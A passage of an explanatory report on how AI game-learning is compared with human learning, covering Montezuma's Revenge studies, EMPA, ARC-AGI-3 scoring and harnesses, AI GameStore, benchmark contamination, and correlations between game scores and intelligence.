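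With all the cues gone, people took an average of 20 minutes, about 11 times as long as in the original, and many gave up even after the researchers more than doubled the pay. The average therefore probably understates how hard this version was. Those who finished still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves the character left. When the researchers turned the original game on its side or reversed the arrow keys, the average time rose to about three minutes.

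The new drawings might have made the game harder to see. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained an agent with an exploration bonus on similar versions of a smaller game. Masking the objects or the ladders hardly changed how fast it learned. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, perhaps because its type of network treats similar patterns alike from the start.

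People playing this smaller game needed about 3,000 key presses with ordinary pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the agent needed about 4 million in both cases. Popular Science puts 4 million key presses at around 37 hours of continuous play. The unfamiliar pictures reduced the gap between people and the agent from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold, so recognising familiar things explains only a small part of people's advantage here.

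These results seem to conflict with the Frostbite experiment, in which blurring the animals made no significant difference. But the blurred version still had recognisable water, ice floes and an igloo. Recognising the animals also isn't much help, because a newcomer can't know in advance that a bird will push the player around. A newcomer who sees a key and a door, by contrast, can tell what to do. Montezuma's Revenge is full of keys and doors, so Dubey and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to how people learn it.

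### EMPA and its built-in knowledge

If people learn quickly because of general knowledge about objects and goals, a program with the same knowledge should also learn quickly. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a program called EMPA, which tries to work out the rules of a game and then uses them to plan.

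EMPA writes its guesses about the rules in a simple language for describing games. A guess specifies how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and how the player wins or loses. After each step, EMPA updates the probability of every guess:

P(rules | what happened) ∝ P(what happened | rules) × P(rules)

All rules start with the same probability, so their ranking depends only on how well they explain what has happened. If the player touches a blue block and the block disappears, rules under which blue blocks are solid become very improbable. EMPA assumes that all blue blocks behave alike, so it applies what it learns from one contact to every blue block in the game.

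To learn faster, EMPA plans to cause kinds of contact between objects that it hasn't yet seen. A game with ten kinds of object has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules but only 45 pairs of different kinds, so a few dozen contacts can reveal most of the rules that matter. For longer plans, EMPA divides its goal into smaller ones, such as getting a key before going to the door, and rewards itself for getting closer to each.

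The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, each with four to six levels. Every object was a block of plain colour, and the colours differed from player to player, so nobody could recognise a key. The researchers measured learning efficiency as:

efficiency = (levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps has an efficiency of 0.005. One who takes 250,000 steps to win two levels and then stops has an efficiency of 0.0000032, about 1,600 times lower. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games, and higher than theirs in about two-thirds. Double DQN, a later version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games. EMPA failed at many of the games when the researchers replaced its planned exploration with random actions.

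EMPA didn't know any of these games in advance, but it had a great deal of help with games of this kind:

- It receives a list of the objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to learn to see.
- The games use the same description language in which EMPA writes its guesses, so the right answer is nearly always among the possibilities it considers.
- It considers only 14 kinds of interaction, such as destroying or collecting an object, and assumes that objects affect each other only by touching.
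- It assumes that the player wins or loses when the number of some kind of object reaches zero.
- The game waits for EMPA's next action, though it kept running while people were thinking.

Montezuma's Revenge doesn't fit these assumptions well. Somebody would have to turn the screen into a list of objects, and EMPA's rules probably couldn't express laser gates that switch on and off by themselves. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not work as well in environments that match its assumptions less closely. They also don't consider Double DQN a serious rival account of human learning, and say they included it to show how much built-in knowledge could help. EMPA is good evidence that a learner can match people's speed without having seen the test game, but its abilities are narrow.

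### Whether the comparison is fair

One argument for accepting pretrained models is that pretraining plays the same role for a model as evolution and childhood do for a person. Nobody adjusts a person's score for what they learned in childhood, and Tsividis and colleagues attribute people's quick learning to knowledge from "evolution, development and culture". Culture includes reading, so it would be inconsistent to penalize a model for what it has read but not a person.

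Before large language models existed, a reviewer of *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* wrote that people and DQN were solving different tasks, because a person meets each new game after years of similar problems and DQN starts from nothing. The paper agrees, and replies that machines should therefore bring rich knowledge to new tasks too. If that is right, pretraining makes the comparison between people and machines fairer than it was with DQN.

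The opposing argument is that people bring general knowledge about objects and goals, whereas a model may already know the map of the particular game. Researchers already make this distinction when they test people. Tsividis and colleagues recruited only people who hadn't played the Atari game being tested, and in the EMPA study they excluded anyone who reported having played the game before. A model that has trained on a map of the pyramid in Montezuma's Revenge shouldn't count as a newcomer to the game, just as a person who had memorised the map wouldn't.

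The two arguments are compatible. Under both, a model may know that keys open doors, and the first gives no reason to let it know where this game's keys are. How much general knowledge to allow is still unresolved. A model may have read about thousands of other games, far more than anyone could play, and this would help it even if its training data never mentioned Montezuma's Revenge.

Chollet proposes to settle this by having tests that compare people with machines rely only on basic knowledge that both have, such as how to count, that objects persist, and that some things pursue goals. Psychologists call this core knowledge, and much of it appears in infancy. The games in ARC-AGI-3 follow this proposal, so familiarity with keys, ladders or other games should give no advantage.

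Other prior knowledge is difficult to exclude. In the EMPA study, people saw only coloured blocks but still tended to assume that a game has exactly one way to win, which they had probably learned from other games. The boundary of core knowledge is also debatable. According to Dubey and colleagues, infants have a primitive notion of objects by two months and start to group similar things at three to five months, but most can't quickly recognise individual objects until they are 18 to 24 months old. A test designer has to decide which of these abilities count as basic.

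Developers can't give a language model core knowledge alone, but a program like EMPA can have a neater version of that knowledge than any person has, in exactly the form the games require. Both might pass a test that relies only on core knowledge, even though they would start with very different knowledge.

For an existing game, testers can at least separate knowledge of the game from knowledge of the world by combining Dubey and colleagues' method with changes to the map. Montezuma's Revenge would then come in four versions:

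| Version | Does a walkthrough help? | Does everyday knowledge of objects help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | yes | yes |
| Rooms and keys rearranged | very little | yes |
| Objects replaced by plain blocks | yes, if the player recognises the game | very little |
| Both changes | very little | very little |

People who have never played the game should take about as long on the rearranged version as on the original, provided the new layout is equally hard. If a model explores the original in five hours and the rearranged version in 50, most of its speed on the original came from already knowing the map.

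## Tests that use games the system has not met

Rearranging the rooms of Montezuma's Revenge makes the map new, but the keys, ladders and skulls stay the same, and a model's training data may describe those too. Some testers instead use games that the system has probably never encountered. Their tests do more than the Montezuma criterion to ensure that the game is new to the system, and most allow much less play.

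### General Video Game AI

The General Video Game AI (GVGAI) competition had a learning track in which an agent practised on some levels of a game for a few minutes and then played others. An agent that had only memorised a sequence of moves would probably fail on the new layouts. The games are written in a short format that lists the objects and rules, so designers can add new games quickly.

Standard reinforcement-learning programs have trouble with these games. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two such programs, DQN and PPO, on six GVGAI games. DQN won 56% of the time in Aliens and 16% in Escape, and never won in the other four. PPO won 64% of the time in Aliens, 12% in both Escape and Sokoban, and 8% in Zelda. Neither program was a competition entry, but the results suggest how hard the games are for a learner with no prior training.

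Li and colleagues were mainly interested in language models and converted 118 of the games into text. Before each move, the model receives the rules in plain English, a map made of typed characters and the position of its own figure, but no record of its earlier moves. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had a win rate of 10.27%. In the six-game comparison, DeepSeek-R1 won 50% of the time in Sokoban and 54.5% in Escape, far more often than the two reinforcement-learning programs.

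A model in this set-up can't learn anything while it plays. If it has just walked into a wall, it has no record of that and may do it again. Li and colleagues also tried giving models up to 20,000 tokens of history, but in most games this didn't lead to more wins. Their results therefore measure how well the models of 2024 and early 2025 could play from a description. Names like Sokoban, Zelda and Boulder Dash suggest that some of the games aren't very new either.

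### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 gives the player no description of the game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, released it in March 2026 as the third test in a series. The first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of static puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. For the third, the foundation hired eleven game developers, who made 135 games.

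The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so a slow model is not at a disadvantage. The player has to work out what the keys do and what the aim is. Each game has at least six levels. The first is a short introduction, and later ones combine what the player has discovered so far.

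The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". They also had to differ from existing video games and from each other. The developers used computer programs to check that the games differed from each other. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. For example, two games with 300-line solutions would fail this check if a single 300-line program could solve both. Chollet's formula for intelligence also uses program length.

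The developers also tried to prevent wins by luck. A player who presses keys at random should beat a level less than once in 10,000 attempts. Introductory levels can be easier to beat this way, and in the first level of the game ls20 the chance is 1 in 355. The developers gave the games four-character names because a descriptive name might give away the aim.

Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", meaning ARC Prize uses them to test companies' models over the internet and there is a small risk that they leak. The last 55 are for a contest in which entrants submit their code and ARC Prize runs it on its own servers. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practice on the public games should help less with the hidden ones.

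### The human baseline and the score

Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that everyone can solve every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the levels that players completed in each public game. In tu93, nine of the ten listed players finished all nine levels. In sp80, two finished all six levels, and three completed only the first.

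For each level, the human baseline is the number of actions used by the middle player among those who finished it (e.g. the third best of four or five). It excludes people who got stuck, so it represents a fairly capable newcomer. On the last level of sp80, the baseline depends on just two people.

*VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for visual games, gives the official score for a completed level as:

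level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. A level the agent doesn't finish scores zero. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on.

Suppose a game has five levels, and an agent finishes the first and fourth with exactly the human number of actions, needs twice as many on the second and third, and fails the fifth. The weights add up to 15, so its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 1) ÷ 15, or about 42%. A second rule stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by finishing others in very few actions. An agent that has completed four of five levels can't score more than 10/15.

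To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. One level of the public game vc33 takes a person about 50 actions, so a model gets about 250. At the usual Atari rate of 15 decisions a second, 250 actions would take about 17 seconds. The Montezuma criterion allows 5.4 million decisions. Each action in ARC-AGI-3 probably matters more than one in an Atari game, but the difference between the two budgets is still very large.

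An earlier preview contest had a much looser budget. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), an entry had eight hours for three hidden games at ten steps a second, or up to 96,000 steps per game. The contest ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. A program could therefore do well by trying everything, a strategy that gets almost no points under the squared score.

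### Scores since the release

The best model at the release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games after ARC Prize revised the scores in April. The first level of a six-level game is worth 1/21 of the game's score, so a model that finished only the first level of every such game, as efficiently as people, would score 4.8%. A score of 0.50% could therefore mean finishing the first level in about one game in ten at the human pace, or in every game with three times as many actions as people take, rather than completing one level in 200.

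| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

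The July figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation announced on 4 December. ARC Prize's set-up at the release was close to what it now calls the Standard harness, because the model's whole reply, including any notes it wrote, carried over to the next turn. ARC Prize described the set-up at the time as having no harness.

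### Two ways of remembering

The two harnesses differ in what a model keeps from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, in a form that only the company that provides the model can read. When the conversation gets too long, that company's software compresses the older parts so that the model can still use them. Neither harness contains hints about the games.

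OpenAI had argued for the second arrangement before Astra appeared. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol as puzzling, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI then switched on retained reasoning and compression, two ordinary settings in its software for developers, and the score tripled. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of the public game cd82, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings on.

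Astra's results also suggest that memory was the main obstacle. ARC Prize tested the model with different amounts of reasoning before each move. With the Standard harness, where Astra had to rely on its notes, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, which let it remember its earlier reasoning, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% from medium to maximum effort.

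Higher reasoning effort also made the Standard runs cheaper, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves. The full test cost $48,090 at medium effort and $26,098 at maximum effort. The best run with the Provider Adapter cost $18,817, or about $340 per game.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies so that every model gets the same software, which is reasonable for a ranking. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter. But Gemini 4 Argon later scored 97.5% with a provider adapter, so OpenAI isn't the only company with this advantage.

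The Provider Adapter seems the better basis for comparing models with people. A person learning a game can remember earlier thoughts without writing them down. The Standard harness discards a model's thoughts after each action except for what it has written down, so it partly tests how well the model takes notes, a useful skill that the human players didn't need.

The adapter also seems consistent with the distinction ARC Prize made in the spring. Kamradt told Push to Talk that the test should exclude help that people write specifically for these games, but allow anything a company offers to all its customers. By that standard, retained reasoning and compression are allowed. But outsiders can't read the stored reasoning, so they can't check how a model learned a game.

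### Astra's actions compared with people's

Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to Live Science. If a person needed 100 actions, Astra would need about 48, and the formula would give it more than 400% if scores were not capped. The cap limits the score for a completed game to 100%, so the test can no longer measure improvement by models as good as Astra.

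These counts probably come from runs with the Provider Adapter, because a model that used so few actions on nearly every level would have scored higher than 62.7%. The counts are strong evidence that Astra can work out the rules of a small, unfamiliar game from very little experience.

When a test limits moves rather than time, a model's success is weaker evidence that it learns faster than people in every sense. The model can reason at length before each move without using any of its budget. People can press a key in a fraction of a second, so they often find it easier to try something than to think about it. The comparison might come out differently with a limit on total time.

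Part of the earlier human advantage may have come from the way the games look. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games with short strings of text instead of grids. In the text versions, people no longer needed fewer steps, even compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.40% on the official test. The copies couldn't be exact because some of the puzzles are spatial, but the result suggests that slow learning wasn't the only reason for the low scores in March.

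OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived. ARC Prize replied that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 isn't proof of AGI. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on the test, had already told Push to Talk the same when every model scored below 1%. Less than six months after the test was released, a big laboratory's commercial model mastered it. Donkers had expected that only a completely new kind of system would do so, and that no big laboratory would manage it with money and computing power.

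### Harnesses built for the public games

Scores on the 25 public games are much less informative than scores on hidden games, because developers can study the public ones. ARC Prize published a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying moves that people made. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho at 100% in July 2026, when the best verified score on hidden games was far lower.

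Some of these systems do learn the games in a meaningful sense. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has the model write a program that imitates the game, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use the program to plan its moves. Its developers report a score of 98.98% on the public games with two Claude models, while GPT-5.6 Sol with the official set-up scored 13.33% on them. The developers also used a stronger model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the higher result, which a person playing a game for the first time can't do.

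A harness can also fit a few games too closely. Before the release, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses using only three games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in one game but stayed at 0% in another.

The contest on the fully private games is a better test of prepared systems. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. According to a press release from the runner-up, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, 4,923 teams competed, with second place 1.40 points behind the winner (about 71.2%) and third place another 11.86 points back (about 59.3%).

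These systems had to run on modest computers without the internet. ARC Prize describes an entry from Tufa Labs, submitted earlier in the year, that ran Qwen 3.6, a freely available model with 27 billion parameters. The team found that hand-made tools made it perform worse. All the entrants built their systems for ARC-AGI-3, so a good result shows that a system can learn new games of this type. Astra's result, by contrast, comes from a model that OpenAI sells for general use.

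### Two minutes with a hundred casual games

Ying and colleagues' AI GameStore, which aims to sample all the games people enjoy, uses ordinary casual games instead of abstract puzzles. The team started with 7,500 games from Apple's App Store and the computer game store Steam. They kept only those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5, and had a language model pick the suitable ones. Another model then wrote a simplified version of each, which people played and asked to have corrected. This took about half an hour per game and produced 100 games.

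The researchers recruited 106 people online. Each person played ten of the games once, for 120 seconds each. Seven models had the same amount of game time, but the game paused every second while they chose their actions for the next second. The models received a description of the game and recent screenshots, and could keep notes.

| | People | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score (human median = 100) | 100 | 8.5 |
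| Game time | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Clock time | 2 minutes | 24 to 36 minutes, the range for all the models |

The score of 8.5 is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores for all 100 games and takes the hundredth root. Very low scores pull it down sharply, although each game counts for at least 1. The models achieved almost nothing in 30 to 40% of the games and usually 10 to 30% of the human score in the others. A model that scored the minimum of 1 in 35 games and 27 in each of the other 65 would get about 8.5 overall. The models' performance was therefore uneven, and they beat the median person in a few easy games.

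Two minutes is enough to find out what the keys do and adjust to the speed of the game, but not to learn much more. In Tsividis and colleagues' Atari experiment, newcomers beat random play within a minute but needed up to 15 minutes to approach a practised tester. AI GameStore therefore mostly measures how well a player can use existing knowledge in a game they have only just seen. People bring a lot of this knowledge. Those who compared the adapted games with the originals rated the similarity of the rules at 85.6 out of 100, so someone who has played the original, or another popular game like it, isn't really a newcomer.

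Ying and colleagues recorded the score every half second, so their data could show whether people improve more than models from the first minute to the second. A better test would give people and models several rounds of each game and compare how much each gains from one round to the next.

The models tested were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and others of that generation, so the 8.5% is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Models improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3 in the following months, and some of that progress very likely carried over. *VISTA* uses AI GameStore's ten public games and the same scale, but newer models would have to play the 90 private games for a fair comparison with the original result.

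### Popular games in a person's playing time

Togelius and his colleagues proposed a much harder test in early 2026. A system should be able to learn any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or the App Store in about as much playing time as a person needs. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, a summary of the paper, puts this at "perhaps tens of hours" for a skilled player. The system must not have encountered the game before, and it cannot practise in a vast number of simulated games.

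A limit of tens of hours is generous compared with one of two minutes, but a top-100 game can contain far more to learn than an ARC-AGI-3 game, which people finish in 20 minutes or less. The proposal also makes it harder to prepare for a particular game by letting testers choose any of the 100.

Togelius and colleagues thought AI was far from meeting this standard. They argued that reinforcement learning needs too much data, and that language models can't build up knowledge over a long period of play. They also pointed out that models that had completed well-known games relied on elaborate software made for those games.

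Later results have weakened two of these arguments. With the Provider Adapter, Astra remembered what it had learned over a whole series of levels, and the adapter contained nothing about the games. In the NetHack run that Kenny described, Astra wrote its own harness.

Nobody seems to have shown that a system meets the full standard. ARC-AGI-3 has no time pressure, three-dimensional scenes or story. Astra's runs of Portal and NetHack don't meet the standard either, because both are old, well-documented games. A fair trial would use recent commercial games, give the system only the screen and the controls, and count the hours. Until someone runs one, the claim that AI is far from this standard is plausible for fast three-dimensional games and doubtful for slow ones.

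A weakness of the proposal is that the most popular games also have the most guides, videos and discussions online. A model's training data may cover a top-100 game in more detail than most of its players know. To ensure that the games are new to the model, testers would have to choose ones released after its training ended.

### The Gambonanza challenge

Christopher Chedeau, a programmer who writes online as vjeux, offers $10,000 of his own money for a smaller version of this test. An AI has to win Gambonanza, a turn-based game inspired by chess in which chance makes every run different. Chedeau won it in about two hours the first time he played. He chose the game because it has no time limit, its screens are predictable and progress is easy to measure.

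His rules are stricter about knowledge than those of the Montezuma criterion:

- The AI sees only the pixels on the screen and acts only with the mouse.
- Nobody may help it after the game starts, and the attempt fails if the game closes.
- Developers may write prompts and programs beforehand, but nothing specific to Gambonanza.
- The AI may write code and search the internet. It may look up how to build a chess program but not how to win this game.
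- Anyone who claims the prize has to send in the complete conversation, the code and a record of the winning run.

Chedeau may switch to a similar game if material about Gambonanza gets into a model's training data. The record he asks for would also answer most of the questions that Krug's video of Montezuma's Revenge left open.

The rules set no limit on playing time. The AI may start the program only once, but it can apparently lose and try again for as long as the program stays open. A very slow learner could win the prize after thousands of games. Chedeau could fix this with a limit of, say, ten hours, five times as long as he needed.

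The page listed no winner in August 2026, and the challenge has no closing date. Astra came out the following month. It may well be able to win Gambonanza, since it has won NetHack, which is much longer and also depends on chance. However, it would have to discover Gambonanza's rules by playing, whereas it could look up NetHack's.

### The budgets compared

| Test | Limit on play | How testers keep the game new |
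| --- | --- | --- |
| Montezuma criterion | under 100 hours | no rule |
| GVGAI learning track | minutes of practice | unseen levels |
| ARC-AGI-3 | five times the human actions per level | 110 of 135 games hidden |
| AI GameStore | 2 minutes | 90 of 100 games hidden |
| Togelius and colleagues | a person's time, perhaps tens of hours | no earlier exposure |
| Gambonanza | none | no game-specific knowledge, right to switch |

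The Montezuma criterion allows 3,000 times as much play as AI GameStore. ARC-AGI-3 bases its limit on how many actions people needed, and it is the only one of the six tests that gives a system a higher score for using less than the full limit. The exact limit therefore matters less, because a slow learner that finishes within it still gets a low score.

### How novelty wears out

Once people can play a new game, they post guides, videos and source code, and the next generation of models may train on them. In response, ARC Prize hid most of the games in ARC-AGI-3, which has more than four hidden games for every public one. Its earlier test, ARC-AGI-2, had about ten public tasks for every private one.

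Keeping the games secret slows the process but doesn't stop it. Whenever ARC Prize tests a company's model on the semi-private games, the company's computers receive every screen. ARC Prize asks the companies whether they have trained on its tests, but has to trust their answers.

Developers can also prepare for hidden games without having access to them. They can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the solutions that worked. After millions of such puzzles, a hidden one will usually resemble something the model has already practised. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this method and says that ARC Prize believes it has happened with the first two ARC-AGI tests, intentionally or not.

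ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles as grids of numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither the name of the test nor any colours. While solving one, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code that ARC puzzles use. It had evidently trained on a lot of ARC material. That doesn't prove that it had trained on similar puzzles or that its score was too high, because knowing the colours doesn't solve a puzzle.

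Newer tests also stay difficult for less time. The best contest score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from about 20% in 2020 to 53.5% in 2024. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from 0.50% to 99.9% in less than six months. Better models explain some of this, and practice on similar tasks may explain some, but it isn't possible to tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

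Testers could check whether a model's high score reflects a general ability to learn or practice on similar games by making a few new games after its release. Suppose the model scores 99% on the old hidden games. If it scores 97% on new games of a quite different kind that people find equally hard, its ability to learn is real. If it scores 40%, the 99% was probably due mostly to practice on similar games.

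New games of that quality take a lot of work to make. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) announced hundreds of games, and the foundation finished 135, each with its own round of human testing. AI GameStore needs only half an hour per game, so its developers can keep replacing old games with new ones indefinitely. But the same method also makes it easier to prepare for the test, because anyone training a model can use it to produce practice games, as Game2Player already does with web games.

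According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. In the meantime, testers can use newly released commercial games. A game that came out last week is new to every model that finished training before then, and nobody has to keep it secret. Testers would have to switch off web search, because players write guides within days, and they would need another game for the next model.

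## What passing or failing says about learning outside games

Testing a system on a game released last week shows whether it can learn that game. Concluding that it would learn other things as quickly requires assuming that its learning ability is general. The best reason to assume this is that people who do well on video games also tend to do well on intelligence tests.

### Video games and intelligence tests in people

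Psychologists express how closely two sets of scores are related as a correlation, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly. Quiroga, Escorial and colleagues (2015), in *Can we reliably measure the general factor of intelligence (g)*, had 188 students play twelve commercial games and take eleven intelligence tests. They estimated what the game scores had in common and what the test scores had in common, leaving out chance variation. These two common factors correlated at 0.93.

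That figure is less impressive than it looks because the games were brain-training games. *Exploring the relationship between video game expertise and fluid intelligence* notes that such games already resemble intelligence tests. It reports a correlation of 0.44 between reasoning ability and players' rank in an ordinary online team game.

In *Intelligence and video games*, Quiroga, Diaz and colleagues later tested 134 students on ten games of other kinds. Over 90% of the students didn't know the games. They played all ten in two 90-minute sessions, so they had at most 18 minutes per game on average. They practised on a few levels without a time limit, then had a fixed time to get as far as they could. The common factors correlated at 0.79, so the link also holds for unfamiliar games and short time budgets.

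Single games were a much weaker guide. The table gives the correlation between each of five games and a test of abstract reasoning. The last column gives the square of each correlation, which is the share of the differences in one score that the other can account for.

| Game | Kind | Correlation | Share accounted for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hook | puzzle | 0.60 | 36% |
| Rail Maze | strategy | 0.55 | 30% |
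| EDGE | platform | 0.43 | 18% |
| Splatoon | shooter | 0.41 | 17% |
| Crazy Pool | sports | 0.37 | 14% |

The lowest of the ten correlations was 0.19. Montezuma's Revenge is a platform game like EDGE, so a psychologist would probably learn only a little from it about a player's reasoning.

Older results on Atari games are similar. Quiroga and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Jones, Dunlap and Bilodeau, in which the correlations ranged from 0.18 for a slalom game to 0.50 for a racing game. They also cite a Space Fortress experiment in which the correlation with an intelligence test rose from 0.28 to 0.68 as people practised. A player's level after some practice may therefore be more informative than their level in the first few minutes.

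*The Relationship Between Game-Related Assessment and Traditional Measures of Cognitive Ability* (Bipp, Wee and colleagues, 2024) combined 52 samples totaling more than 6,100 adults. The average correlation between game scores and cognitive test scores was 0.30, or 0.45 after a correction for imprecise measurement. Scores on games that psychologists had designed to measure ability correlated no more strongly with test scores than scores on other games did. The average is far below the 0.79 that Quiroga and colleagues found, mainly because most of the studies compared one game score with one test score, while Quiroga and colleagues compared what a whole set of games had in common with what a whole set of tests had in common.

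### Why the link may not hold for machines

These correlations describe how people differ. People all learn with the same kind of brain, so someone who picks up one thing quickly tends to pick up others quickly. Developers, however, can build a program for a single purpose. Agent57 beats the professional tester on 57 Atari games but would fail an intelligence test because it can't read the questions.

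A language model can at least take both kinds of test, but Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* why a group of models still isn't like a group of people. Developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so newer models are better than older ones at everything. Most models also train on overlapping collections of text, and laboratories try to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks.

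Game scores can correlate strongly with scores on other tasks just because newer models tend to do better on both. A 2026 model may beat a 2023 model at both Tetris and chemistry even if the two skills are unrelated. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons why models improve at many tasks at once. In a "deep" world, performance on all sorts of tasks depends on one underlying ability, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters for a game test because a pass in the contingent world may only mean that developers worked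 on games.

### Game scores and other benchmarks

Several researchers have measured how much of the difference between models a single common factor explains. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers the most models of the three analyses named here, though Krakauer also cites a larger one by Ilić and Gignac.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Differences due to one factor |
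| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023 | about half |

According to Krakauer, the corresponding figure in people is usually 40 to 60%. The number of factors is less certain than the table suggests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

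Epoch AI's analysis is the most relevant because it includes games. Balrog, a set of games for language models, has a weight of 0.27 on the common factor, close to the highest weight of 0.30, for a set of difficult science questions. So models that do well on science questions also tend to do well on these games. But a benchmark based on the factory-building game Factorio isn't among the twelve with the most weight. It counts more towards a second, smaller factor, as do office and computer tasks. Anthropic's Claude models score high on this second factor, and several OpenAI models score low. Epoch AI takes the factor as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic has concentrated on office and computer tasks.

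In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings of models on different benchmarks. It warns that correlations are higher when benchmarks cover models from many years, for the same reason as in the shoe-size example. Krakauer's figures fit this warning. On four benchmarks, the common factor accounted for 92% of the differences among models from the year to March 2024, but only 64% among those released since September 2024. However, the later group had only four models, too few to establish a decline.

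*lmgame-Bench* (2025) compares models released within about half a year of each other. It ranks eight of them on six games and tries to predict each ranking from their results in language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. The predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.93 for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and between 0.82 and 0.87 for Tetris, Candy Crush and the courtroom game Ace Attorney. For Super Mario Bros. and the number puzzle 2048, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.25.

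The high figures are weak evidence, because a formula with five weights and a constant can fit eight models quite well by chance. The low figures are also weak evidence, because scores can vary so much between runs that no formula could reliably predict the ranking. One model's score in Super Mario Bros. averaged 2,126 with a standard deviation of 1,778.

Results from language games are just as mixed. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) reports correlations from −0.04 to 0.98 between one dialogue game and various cognitive tests. How well a game predicts other results depends on the game and on the results being predicted.

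These studies all compare skills that models already have. The premise of generality is about how fast a system learns new skills, but a model could rank high on every benchmark here without learning anything during the tests.

### Training on games and testing elsewhere

Researchers can avoid the problem of release dates with an experiment in which they train a model on one game and see what else improves. *lmgame-Bench* reports such an experiment, which used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a simplified Sokoban and another on a simplified Tetris.

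| Task | Before | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban, small board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
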